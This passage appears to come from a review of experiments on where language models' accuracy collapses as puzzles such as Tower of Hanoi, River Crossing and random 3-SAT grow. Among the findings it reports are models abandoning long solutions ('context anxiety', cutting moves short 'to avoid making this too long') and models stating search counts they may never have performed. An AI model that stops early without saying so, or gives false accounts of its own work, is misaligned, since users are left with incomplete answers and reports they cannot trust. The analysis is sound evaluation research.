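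This is good evidence that output length isn't the full explanation, but even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The experiment also can't show whether splitting the task helped, because the group didn't ask Gemini for whole solutions in one response. Instead, they compared it with curves for Claude and R1 that they read off the Apple plots. And since one wrong move in any request still spoiled the attempt, errors could accumulate as they do in a single long answer.

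In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves. They struggled with 4 or more disks, and mostly made legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

### Did the models choose to stop?

Lawsen's other explanation is that models know how to continue but decide not to. In one replication that a user posted on Twitter, a model cut its list of moves short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. The models clearly knew the algorithm, but this doesn't show that they could have carried it out move by move, which is what the Apple study tested. They could also have memorised the recursive program, since it is a textbook example.

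Igbinedion and colleagues looked for such decisions systematically. They used language models as judges to flag reasoning in which a model remarked that the full answer would be too long to write out, a pattern they call context anxiety. By their count, giving up for this reason accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of R1's. These were two of the main models in the Apple study, so the objection is serious. The share was 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking and between 5% and 20% for the other three models.

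Still, giving up can't explain most of the decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest share of such failures, at 5%, but the lowest accuracy at almost every size. Among puzzles of the same size given to the same model, accuracy was 15 points lower when the reasoning contained such a remark, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 84 points between 6 and 10 disks. The judges also made mistakes in a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning. They flagged 21% of those that human readers considered free of such remarks and missed 20% of those the readers had marked.

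The team also tried to train the habit away by fine-tuning the open model gpt-oss-20b on successful reasoning that contained no remarks about length. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. On 7 disks, the rate of flagged reasoning fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of correct solutions rose only from one to two out of 30. On a different task, finding the shortest path through a 5 × 5 grid, accuracy rose from 3% to 30%. For this model, reluctance to write long answers seems to have mattered on the grid but not much on the larger Hanoi puzzles.

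### River Crossings with no solution

The objection to River Crossing was simpler and correct. The original experiment used a three-seat boat even with 6 or more pairs. With three seats, the puzzle can be solved only for up to 5 pairs, so the models scored zero on problems with no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes but replied that the main finding stands, because most models already failed with 3 pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

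The Spanish replication suggests that this early failure was due to the particular models tested rather than the puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats of two to four seats, and ran each version ten times. The model solved the two-seat versions without much trouble, including the 3-pair puzzle that the Apple study's models had failed to solve. It also reliably solved 100 pairs with four seats. Its success rate was lowest, and its token use highest, on 4 and 5 pairs with three seats.

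A four-seat boat makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the model can repeat this round trip until everyone is across. For 100 pairs that takes 197 crossings, which alternate between these two moves. With three seats, two pairs no longer fit, so the solver has to split pairs up without leaving an actor exposed. A map that plotted only the number of pairs would show failure at 4 and 5 pairs and success at 100, but not that the size of the boat explains the difference.

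The number of moves is no better as a common scale for all four puzzles. The models Apple tested solved Hanoi puzzles of roughly 100 moves in more than half of their runs, yet failed at River Crossing puzzles of 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models saw few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. Lawsen's explanation is that finding each move takes more work in some puzzles than in others. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, while in Blocks World the solver has to choose among many. Both explanations are plausible, and the sweep cannot distinguish them because it varied neither familiarity nor the number of choices.

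### Should the models have had tools?

Khan and colleagues object that the Apple study prevented models from writing and running code, which is how a capable system would normally solve such a puzzle. Without tools, o4-mini failed on River Crossing with five pairs and three seats, and in some cases declared solvable versions impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning, solved the five-pair version by exhaustive search. On 20 pairs with four seats, GPT-4o's program produced an invalid solution. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it detected the error by running a simulation, switched to moving people in pairs, and succeeded. These results come from individual conversations, so they show what can happen but don't give success rates.

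Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and compare using tools to asking for software in an exam on integrating by hand. The two sides are measuring different things. The Apple curves measure how reliably a model can carry out a long procedure in text, and a Python program that does the work is little evidence of that. But someone who plans to use a model with a code interpreter needs its success rate with the interpreter, which the curves don't provide.

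### Changing the procedure

Experiments that changed the procedure give the clearest sign that the collapse depends on it. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues produced their million-move solution for 20 disks with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They requested one move at a time, and the model returned each move along with the new position, which went into the next request.

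The safeguards were the vote on each move and the rule that discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. No program checked whether the moves were right. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two independent runs had no errors in common, which suggested that voting would work. The team completed the million-move solution only once, but the trial and the vote counts along the way are stronger evidence of reliability than the single success.

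The Spanish experiment and the one by Meyerson and colleagues both split the puzzle into many requests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at 8 disks in the former and the much weaker gpt-4.1-mini succeeded at 20 in the latter. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy, asked for one move at a time and used voting. Either the single-move requests or the voting could explain much of the gap. The strategy alone is unlikely to explain it, because a rule for each move did not prevent the decline that Raju and Netrapalli measured in long answers.

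In a March 2026 study, Pushkin and Abbé put the optimal strategy in every prompt and compared three methods: writing the whole solution at once, writing as many moves as the model chose before restarting from the new position, and writing one move per request. Writing one move per request was generally the most accurate, except with GPT-5.2 on larger checkers puzzles, where restarting worked better.

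Voting then delayed the collapse to larger puzzles, but it stopped helping at the hard steps in checker jumping, where GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. The researchers' remedy, LEAD, first collects several answers for a single move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest.

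This works because a step can be hard only when an answer begins there. On one step of the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. These are its success rates on complete puzzles, at a low reasoning effort and mostly from 50 runs each:

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
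|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per request | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| With voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| With LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The middle row shows how mapping success by size can mislead. With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzles with 14 and 16 checkers of each colour and mostly failed on those with 13, 15 and 17. Testing only even sizes would have put the capability boundary above 16, while testing only odd sizes would have put it below 13. With only one instance per size, one awkward position can decide the result for a whole cell.

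LEAD uses a lot of tokens. On 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini had a success rate of 0% with one answer per move, using about 380,000 tokens per attempt. Its success rate rose to 16% with voting, which used 1.3 million tokens, and to 56% with LEAD, which used 5.6 million.

### What the sweep settled

The Apple study established where certain early-2025 models failed when they had to write a full solution in one response, without tools and within 64,000 tokens. Later figures closely support its Tower of Hanoi result, with the 50% boundary between 7 and 8 disks for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, and between 8 and 10 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The River Crossing result holds for the models in the study but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These boundaries may not hold for newer systems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits*, an April 2026 study of nine puzzles, extends such tests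 to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro.

The sweep did not establish why accuracy fell, because each extra disk enlarges the position and lengthens both the solution and the text that the model has to keep track of. Meyerson and colleagues separated these factors by keeping every request short, and error rates per move then hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that the length of the answer matters more than the number of disks, at least for models that are given a strategy. It is still unknown whether the models in the Apple study failed because errors accumulated steadily or because the way they worked changed. Answering that would require the error rate at each move when all earlier moves were correct, measured at several sizes and with enough runs to compare them, and the published accuracies don't include this information.

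## Experiments on problems with a phase transition of their own

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, some problems themselves change suddenly as a parameter varies, and several groups have tested whether language models fail at the same point. They usually use random 3-SAT. The results are easy to misread because the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" at the same point where the problems are hardest for many programs to solve.

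### How random 3-SAT works

A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. A clause such as "A or B or not C" holds if at least one of its three parts is true, so it fails only when A and B are false and C is true, which is one of the eight combinations of values. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause hold. To generate a random formula, an experimenter picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half.

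The most important parameter is the number of clauses per variable, m/n. A random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. If m/n is fixed above ln 2/ln(8/7), about 5.19, this number approaches zero as n grows, so almost all large formulas above that ratio are unsatisfiable.

The actual switch comes earlier, near 4.267. At that ratio, a formula with 100 variables has more than 200,000 solutions on average, yet many formulas have none. A minority with huge numbers of solutions pulls up the average.

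The switch is abrupt because many variables become frozen, meaning they have the same value in every solution. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen at values that don't satisfy it. Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues (1999) estimate in *2+p-SAT* that about half the variables are frozen at the threshold. A random clause then makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability (1/2 × 1/2)³, or 1/64. At that rate, a formula stays satisfiable for about 64 more clauses on average, whether it has a thousand variables or a million. For a million variables, 64 clauses change the ratio of clauses to variables by only 0.000064.

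Friedgut showed in the 1990s that the switch becomes sharper as n grows, but his result left open whether the ratio at which it happens settles on a fixed value. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reports that Gaia Carenini, and shortly afterwards OpenAI, proved in 2026 that it does for every clause size.

Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) then proved in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* that the 3-SAT threshold is at most 4.26678, the value physicists had predicted. The highest lower bound listed in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) is only 3.52, so the exact value is still unproven.

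### Finite-size scaling

Friedgut's result means that the ratio at which 90% of formulas are satisfiable and the ratio at which 10% are satisfiable move arbitrarily close together as n grows. Researchers measure how quickly this happens with a technique called finite-size scaling. They plot the share of satisfiable formulas against the ratio α = m/n, with one curve for each number of variables. The curves for larger n are steeper. The researchers then replace α on the horizontal axis with

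nᵃ(α/α_c − 1),

where α_c is the threshold. This stretches the steeper curves more than the others. If a single exponent a makes all the curves coincide, the width of the transition shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵃ.

Carenini proved in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* that the transition spans at most on the order of n/log n clauses for n variables. *Turing Agent* (2026) gives a much tighter result for 3-SAT. If clauses are added one at a time, the number at which the formula becomes unsatisfiable has a variance that grows at most in proportion to n, so its standard deviation is at most of order √n clauses, or 1/√n in clauses per variable. With a = 1/2, quadrupling the number of variables halves the width. If the fall from 90% to 10% took 0.8 clauses per variable at 100 variables, it would take 0.4 at 400 and 0.08 at 10,000.

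The switch is a phase transition in the strict sense because it steadily sharpens as the problems grow. A steep curve at one size would not be enough to show a phase transition, either in formulas or in a language model's accuracy.

The value 4.267 applies only to large formulas. With three variables, each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable only when its clauses rule out all eight. Half of random formulas with 19 clauses are still satisfiable, even though the ratio of clauses to variables is more than 6. In experiments with very few variables, the transition is therefore wide and occurs at a different ratio.

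### Why the threshold is hard for many solvers

A standard solver guesses the value of a variable, works out the consequences, and goes back to try the other value when it reaches a contradiction. With few clauses per variable, there are many solutions, so the solver can keep most of its guesses. With many clauses per variable, contradictions appear after a few guesses, so each branch of the search is short. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, but a wrong guess may not produce a contradiction until many guesses later.

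*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) checked this pattern with the Glucose solver on 500 formulas at each of eight ratios. At both formula sizes, 100 and 200 variables, the solver typically ran into more contradictions at ratios from 4.0 to 4.5 than at ratios from 3.0 to 3.5 or from 5.5 to 6.0.

However, the pattern depends on the solver. In *Random 3-SAT*, Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003) increased the number of variables at fixed ratios to find the ratio at which running time starts to grow exponentially. This was near 3.8 for GRASP, which guesses and backtracks, and near 3 for CPLEX, which treats the formula as an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. For CUDD, which builds a compact description of all the solutions at once, running time was already exponential at 0.5 and had no peak at the threshold.

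Even for GRASP and CPLEX, running time grows exponentially when the number of clauses per variable is above the threshold, though more slowly, so Coarfa and colleagues call the pattern "easy–hard–less-hard". The hardest ratio depends on the method, so a different ratio might be hardest for a language model that solved formulas in its own way.

### Language models on menu puzzles

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) turned random formulas into puzzles about ordering food. Each clause became a person, such as someone who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie. The model had to choose dishes so that everyone got at least one they liked or avoided at least one they disliked. If no choice worked, it had to return empty lists. The test used about 5,000 formulas with 1 to 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable.

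GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did well at low and high ratios of clauses to variables, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region, which Hazra and colleagues define as the ratios where some random formulas are satisfiable and some are not. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy ones. On 2-SAT, where clauses have only two parts and the threshold is one clause per variable, the other models again did worst near the threshold, while R1 was almost perfect.

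R1's written reasoning resembled a solver's search in that it tried values, reached contradictions and went back to earlier choices. In the hard region, R1 often correctly classified a formula as satisfiable but failed to find a satisfying assignment. A test that required only a "yes" or "no" answer would have missed those failures.

Lucky guessing may explain part of the decline in the other models. With 10 variables and 10 clauses, a random assignment has a (7/8)¹⁰, or 26%, chance of satisfying the whole formula. With 43 clauses, the chance is 0.3%. Hazra and colleagues found that the other models were more accurate on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, whereas R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share. Guessing would produce this pattern in the other models, but so would a weak search that finds a solution only when there are many.

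The formulas were also small. A formula with 10 variables has only 1,024 possible assignments. R1's success shows that it could search a space of that size, but is little evidence of how it would do on larger formulas. The models are also old, as all five date from early 2025 or before. Later studies that include newer models such as GPT-5 show that the choice of score matters at least as much as the choice of model.

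### The base-rate trap

Suppose a model answers "satisfiable" to every formula without reading it. Its accuracy at each ratio equals the share of formulas that are satisfiable, so it drops sharply at the threshold. A slightly cleverer model might count the clauses and answer "satisfiable" below a ratio of 4.27 and "unsatisfiable" above it. The table uses invented shares for formulas of one size:

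| Clauses per variable | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.27 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable formulas | 99% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Accuracy of always answering "satisfiable" | 99% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Accuracy of counting clauses | 99% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 99% |

Always answering "satisfiable" without trying to solve the formula gives a curve that looks like a collapse of reasoning. Counting clauses instead, still without trying to solve the formula, gives a curve that dips at the threshold and recovers beyond it, much like a real solver's.

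Finite-size scaling would not detect that a model always answers "satisfiable". The model's accuracy would equal the share of instances that are satisfiable, so its accuracy curves would become steeper as n grows and coincide after rescaling. A model's accuracy can therefore pass this strict test for a phase transition even when its behaviour stays the same and only the correct answers change.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), an earlier version of their study, Hazra and colleagues drew their test problems from a pool of 60,000 formulas, of which 39,909 were satisfiable. Always answering "satisfiable" would have scored about 67% on the yes-or-no version of the task. GPT-4 Turbo was the only model in that study whose accuracy recovered at high ratios, and it was also the best at recognising unsatisfiable formulas. The other models' accuracy stayed low there, as one would expect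 of models that lean towards "satisfiable".

### Pairs that differ by one edit

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found this bias in many of the 12 models they tested. They first generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models kept answering "satisfiable", so they were almost always right at 3.5 and almost always wrong at 5.0 and above. GPT-5 and o1 were clear exceptions. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, but this decline was much more gradual than the decline in the share of formulas that were actually satisfiable, and it came at higher ratios.

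The researchers also prompted the models to give the number of guesses and contradictions in their search. These counts had no consistent peak near the threshold, although a real solver's counts did. This is weak evidence about how the models worked, because a model can output a count of guesses it never made.

To remove the advantage of favoring one answer, Zhang, Chen and Chen built pairs of nearly identical formulas. They took unsatisfiable formulas and made each one satisfiable with a single edit, such as removing the "not" from one variable. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. They call the share of pairs it gets right the accurate differentiation rate.

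On these pairs, a model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% but a differentiation rate of 0%. Counting clauses does no better, because the two formulas have the same number of clauses or differ by one. Tossing a coin for each formula would give 25%, so a rate well below that indicates that a model tends to give both formulas the same answer.

On formulas with 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was about 50% accurate. Differentiation rates often fell below 20%, which is worse than coin tossing and a sign of bias. GPT-5 classified both formulas correctly in 79% of pairs with 25 variables.

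GPT-5's success rate was 35% with 50 variables, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit, so the 35% must exclude unfinished runs. If the researchers tried the usual 70 pairs, the rate is based on about 14 of them at most. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 successes in 14 is 16% to 61%. The time limit is a test condition, like a token budget, and a longer one might have moved the boundary.

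The pairs show that accuracy declines with the number of variables, but not whether it dips at the threshold. All the unsatisfiable formulas came from ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, and the researchers varied the number of variables, not the ratio.

A comparison with 2-SAT helps to separate search from other difficulties. Efficient methods can solve any 2-SAT formula without a long search, so a model that fails mainly because of the search should do much better on it. GPT-5 did, and it still performed strongly with 50 variables. Claude Opus 4 didn't do much better, and it increasingly answered "satisfiable" as formulas grew.

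Zhang, Chen and Chen also translated the formulas into problems about choosing points in a network and problems about packing boxes. Most models gave matching answers in more than 80% of cases. This is only weak evidence of consistent reasoning, because a model that always answered "yes" would give matching answers every time.

Another remedy is to ask the model for proof. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), a study of seven open models, also found that over-predicting "satisfiable" can inflate accuracy. It therefore reports a second score, which counts a "satisfiable" answer as correct only if the model also gives an assignment that satisfies every clause. A program can check the assignment quickly, and a model can't pass by just giving the more common answer.

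### Chains of equal variables

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a different problem, which has two thresholds. Each model received a list of statements such as "a1 = a7" and had to say whether two particular variables were equal. The answer is "yes" if a chain of statements connects them. To generate a problem with n variables, the researchers went through every pair and, with probability p, included a statement that the two were equal.

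When p is below 1/n, each variable appears in less than one statement on average, and the variables form many small groups. Just above 1/n, one group, called the giant component, starts to contain a substantial share of all the variables. Near p = ln n/(n − 1), the last isolated variables join it and almost every pair of variables is equal. With 144 variables, each variable appears in an average of about one statement at the first threshold and about five at the second.

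DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode got more than 85% of questions wrong near the second threshold. R1's error rate never exceeded 3.5% on problems of up to 144 variables, and it peaked closer to the first threshold. The error rates of the newer reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, peaked at about 1%. Gemini 3 Flash, which the study classes as a non-reasoning model, peaked at about 22%.

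V3.2 was wrong 4.4% of the time when a single statement connected the two variables, about 58% of the time when the chain had two statements, and about 85% when it had three. The right answer is "yes" whenever a chain exists, so V3.2 must have been answering "no" to most questions that needed more than one step. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be wrong half the time, so the 85% error rate is far worse than random, although Zheng and colleagues describe these error rates as near random.

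This bias alone would produce a steep rise in errors. In a large problem with an average of two statements per variable, the giant component contains about 80% of the variables, so about 63% of pairs are equal. With five statements per variable, about 99% are. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be wrong about 63% and 99% of the time, regardless of difficulty. V3.2's errors near the second threshold largely reflect how often the correct answer was "yes", although Zheng and colleagues attribute them to the complexity of the network.

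Repeated attempts support the bias explanation. The researchers also ran V3.2 at a higher temperature and counted a question as correct if any of five answers was right. A model that guessed by tossing a coin would pass 97% of questions this way, but V3.2's error rate stayed high near the transition. Rephrasing the question in terms of connected points in a graph considerably reduced V3.2's errors, so at least part of the failure came from the wording.

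R1's errors have a different explanation. They peaked where the chains between variables were longest, and the error rate rose from about 0.04% for chains of three statements to 0.78% for chains of seven. If each statement added the same small risk of error, the rate would have risen only 2.3-fold, but it rose about 20-fold. So longer chains seem to have made errors more likely at each step, although rates this low may be based on very few errors.

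R1 also did worse when asked ten questions about one network than when asked one question per network. With 200 variables, its error rate near the transition exceeded 10% even with one question per network. The low peak of 3.5% therefore applies only to the sizes at which the researchers measured it.

### Separating hard searches from biased answers

A drop that coincides with a problem's phase transition shows that the model's score is sensitive to something that changes there. In random 3-SAT, several things change together. As the ratio rises, the satisfiable share falls, solutions become rarer, the formula becomes longer, and the search becomes harder and then less hard. Three explanations for errors on yes-or-no questions make different predictions when satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are scored separately:

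| | Hard search | Bias towards "satisfiable" | Counting clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable formulas | least accurate near the threshold | accurate at every ratio | accurate only at low ratios |
| Unsatisfiable formulas | more accurate well above the threshold | inaccurate at every ratio | accurate only at high ratios |
| Both formulas in a pair | least accurate near the threshold | almost never right | almost never right |

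The simplest improvement is to test equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each ratio. Near the threshold, an experimenter can generate random formulas, classify them with a solver and discard the surplus. Far from the threshold, one of the two kinds is too rare to find this way.

One-edit pairs don't solve this at high ratios. Panchenko (2026) proves in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* that, for almost all large formulas at any fixed ratio above the threshold, every assignment violates at least some fixed share of the clauses. Changing one clause therefore can't make such a formula satisfiable.

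An experimenter could instead choose an assignment first and keep only random clauses that it satisfies. This guarantees a solution at any ratio, but it also makes the chosen assignment easier to guess. Of the eight ways to negate the variables in a clause, the method excludes the one that makes all three parts false. Each part is true in four of the remaining seven, so each variable appears in the form that matches the chosen assignment 4/7 of the time. With enough clauses, a model could guess most of the assignment by counting how often each variable is negated.

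If a model has to give a satisfying assignment, it gets no credit for guessing "satisfiable". Unsatisfiable formulas usually have no short proof that it could give instead. Coarfa and colleagues cite a result that, above a ratio of 5.2, proofs in the logical system underlying standard solvers grow exponentially with the number of variables. A correct "unsatisfiable" could therefore still be a guess, so satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas need separate scores.

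Comparing formulas within one cell would test search difficulty more directly. If the number of variables, the ratio and the correct answer are the same, neither a fixed answer nor a count of clauses can explain why a model solves some formulas and not others. The experimenter could record how many contradictions a standard solver runs into on each formula and check whether the model's success rate falls as that number rises. A clear relationship would be good evidence that hard searches cause the errors. If there were no clear relationship, the result would be harder to interpret, because a formula that is hard for one solver can be easy for another.

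Neither Hazra and colleagues nor Zhang, Chen and Chen tested equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas across the threshold. Such a test would also have to allow for accuracy that falls and then rises again as the ratio increases, because any search method that assumes a single boundary can then give wrong results.

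## Experiments that vary several parameters at once

Most of the experiments described so far changed one problem parameter and held the others fixed, which gives a curve. Changing two together gives a surface, which can have features that no single curve shows. Two parameters may trade off, as in the invented map of list additions, where the model could handle longer lists if the numbers had fewer digits. They may also interact, so the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In River Crossing, extra pairs made the puzzle hard for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a three-seat boat but hardly mattered with a four-seat one.

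### Two sweeps that miss a failure

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked seven models to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph. They varied the number of words to count and the minimum size of the paragraph, with 20 random tasks per setting and five attempts at each. These are the shares of tasks that DeepSeek-R1 got right at least once (pass@5):

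| Minimum paragraph size | 1 word to count | 3 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 150 | 90% | 55% | 35% |

Varying only the number of words, in short paragraphs, would produce the top row, which is flat. Varying only the paragraph size, with one word to count, would produce the first column, which falls by 5 points. Adding the two effects predicts a score of 90% for six words in a longer paragraph, but R1 scored 35%. All seven models did worse in that cell than the two effects predict, although o1 fell short by only one task.

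An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the noise of four cells. Its standard error is about twice that of one cell, so estimating it as precisely as a single cell takes about four times as many tasks per cell. Even so, R1's 55-point gap is almost four standard errors.

The constant-error model can explain part of this interaction. If R1 has to compare every word in the paragraph with every word on the list, the number of steps is the product of the two parameters. A pass@5 of 35% corresponds to a success rate of about 8% per attempt, if all tasks are equally hard. With a third as many comparisons, the rate per attempt would be the cube root of that, or 44%, and pass@5 would be 94%, close to the 95% R1 scored on six words in short paragraphs. The same calculation predicts 82% for three words in a longer paragraph, but R1 scored only 55%.

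Scoring by pass@5 also helps hide the decline. Under this model, the success rate per attempt in short paragraphs would fall from 87% with one word to 44% with six, but pass@5 would fall only from 100% to 94%.

### Longer tasks that are meant to be no harder

Malek and colleagues wanted tasks that become more tedious for a person without becoming harder to understand. In one, the model had to pick which of four assignments makes a logical formula true, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. With 16 variables, o1's accuracy fell from 100% on formulas nested up to 4 levels deep to 35% on formulas nested up to 12 levels deep.

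Tedium and difficulty are harder to separate in their travel-planning task, where the model must find a route through a given number of cities within a budget. R1's pass@5 fell from 90% on routes through 5 of 10 cities to 5% on routes through 8 of 20. More cities mean more possible routes, so the search becomes harder as well as longer.

The cleanest test of tedium added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic stories, which lengthens the text without adding a step to the solution. Adding 60 sentences lowered R1's pass@5 from 75% to 50% in stories with one irrelevant person, and from 55% to 35% in stories with six. The numbers of irrelevant sentences and people seem to have roughly additive effects, unlike the parameters in word counting. But with only 20 tasks per combination, the experiment could have missed an interaction of 40 percentage points.

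### Nine factors, one at a time

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) identified nine factors that can make an algebra problem harder, including nesting depth, the number of dependent steps and the number of digits. They varied one factor at a time, keeping the other eight at their lowest level, and tested seven models with 8 billion to 235 billion weights.

Their main result concerns sums of small products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. Every model solved all the problems with up to 12 products and none with 30 or more. Patil and colleagues attribute this to a limit on working memory in the models' shared architecture. A shared cap on output length could also explain why small and large models failed at the same point, but the paper doesn't report a token budget.

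The sample sizes are also uncertain. The paper states that each level had 50 problems, but it reports scores of 17%, 25% and 67%, which are impossible with 50 problems. Elsewhere it mentions 50 problems per factor, which would fit these scores but leave only about four problems per level for a factor with 12 levels. On one such factor, GPT-4o Mini's score fell from 100% at four dependent steps to 0% at five. If each score came from only four problems, the true success rate could have been as low as 47% at four steps and as high as 53% at five, so the real decline may have been much more gradual.

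This design could not detect interactions between factors, even with large samples. The nine factors have 89 levels in total, which can be combined in about 690 million ways. Patil and colleagues tested only the settings where at most one factor was above its minimum, like the top row and first column of the word-counting table. They did not deliberately raise any of the 36 pairs of factors together.

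They nevertheless draw two conclusions about interactions: that difficult operations such as powers cause severe failures only in otherwise complex problems, and that long numbers are a problem in multiplication but not in addition. Their tests of difficult operations used only the simplest expressions, and their tests of long numbers used only multiplication. Both conclusions are plausible, but they come from earlier research, not these experiments.

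They also call two of the factors independent because Llama 3 8B did about as well as the other models on one and much worse on the other. This shows that the factors test different weaknesses, but raising both at once could still reduce performance more than their separate effects suggest.

### Search depth and number of branches

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of branches and the lookahead in a path-finding problem. They gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from a start to a goal. The number of branches is the number of links that leave the start, only one of which leads to the goal. The lookahead is the number of steps a search must take along all the branches at once before it can tell which first move is right. If only one link leaves the start, the lookahead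 is 1, however far away the goal is.

o3-mini found 99% of the paths in the hard problems of NLGraph, an existing benchmark, and R1 found 96%. Those problems have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8, so they cover only a small part of the parameter space. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated ten graphs for each combination of a lookahead between 2 and 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. Accuracy fell to zero for every model they tested across this range. For the reasoning models, it fell at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier with more branches. The larger o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none with more.

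Rameshkumar and colleagues describe the drop as abrupt. With ten graphs per cell, the standard error at a 50% success rate is 16 points, so the data locate the boundary only roughly and give little information about its width.

Increasing either the number of branches or the lookahead also lengthens the list of links. Every branch has to be about as long as the correct one, so a graph with 8 branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least 800 points, and the list grows with the product of the two parameters. Even if only the length of the list mattered, models would still fail at a smaller lookahead when there were more branches. Adding irrelevant links while keeping both parameters fixed would separate the effect of length from the effects of branching and lookahead.

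Other results suggest that many failures come from trouble finding the next link in a long, shuffled list, rather than from choosing between branches. On chains without branches, where the model only has to follow the links, accuracy still fell as the chains grew. When the links were listed in path order, all models were nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues also read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a necessary link partway along the path. Token limits are a less likely cause, since R1 and o3-mini rarely reached them.

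The researchers then turned the same graphs into proofs. Each link became a sentence such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", with invented words in place of real ones, and the model had to name only the next step. The reasoning models now failed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. Accuracy levelled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, which is what guessing would give, so a boundary set at 50% accuracy is meaningless for the two-branch problems. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, apparently because it gave very short answers and guessed.

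Rameshkumar and colleagues measured real data to see how much of this range matters in practice. In ogbl-wikikg2, a large knowledge graph (a network of facts about people, places and things), about 99% of pairs of points have a lookahead of 100 or less, so nearly all pairs lie in the region where reasoning models succeed. But some real graphs have points with thousands of branches, far more than the 16 in the experiment. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, half the proofs have more than about 16 lines and a quarter have more than about 32.

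The comparison with proofs is weak because the number of lines does not measure lookahead. A line can follow directly from the one before it without any search, so a proof of 32 lines may be much easier than a graph with a lookahead of 32. The comparison with knowledge graphs is better, but it wrongly assumes that questions are equally likely to be about any pair of points.

### Adding conditions or changing the form of the solution

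How a problem grows may matter as much as how far it grows. *X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adding conditions that rule out some existing solutions and restructuring the problem so that its solutions take a different form. It reports that models cope fairly well with extra conditions but much worse with restructuring.

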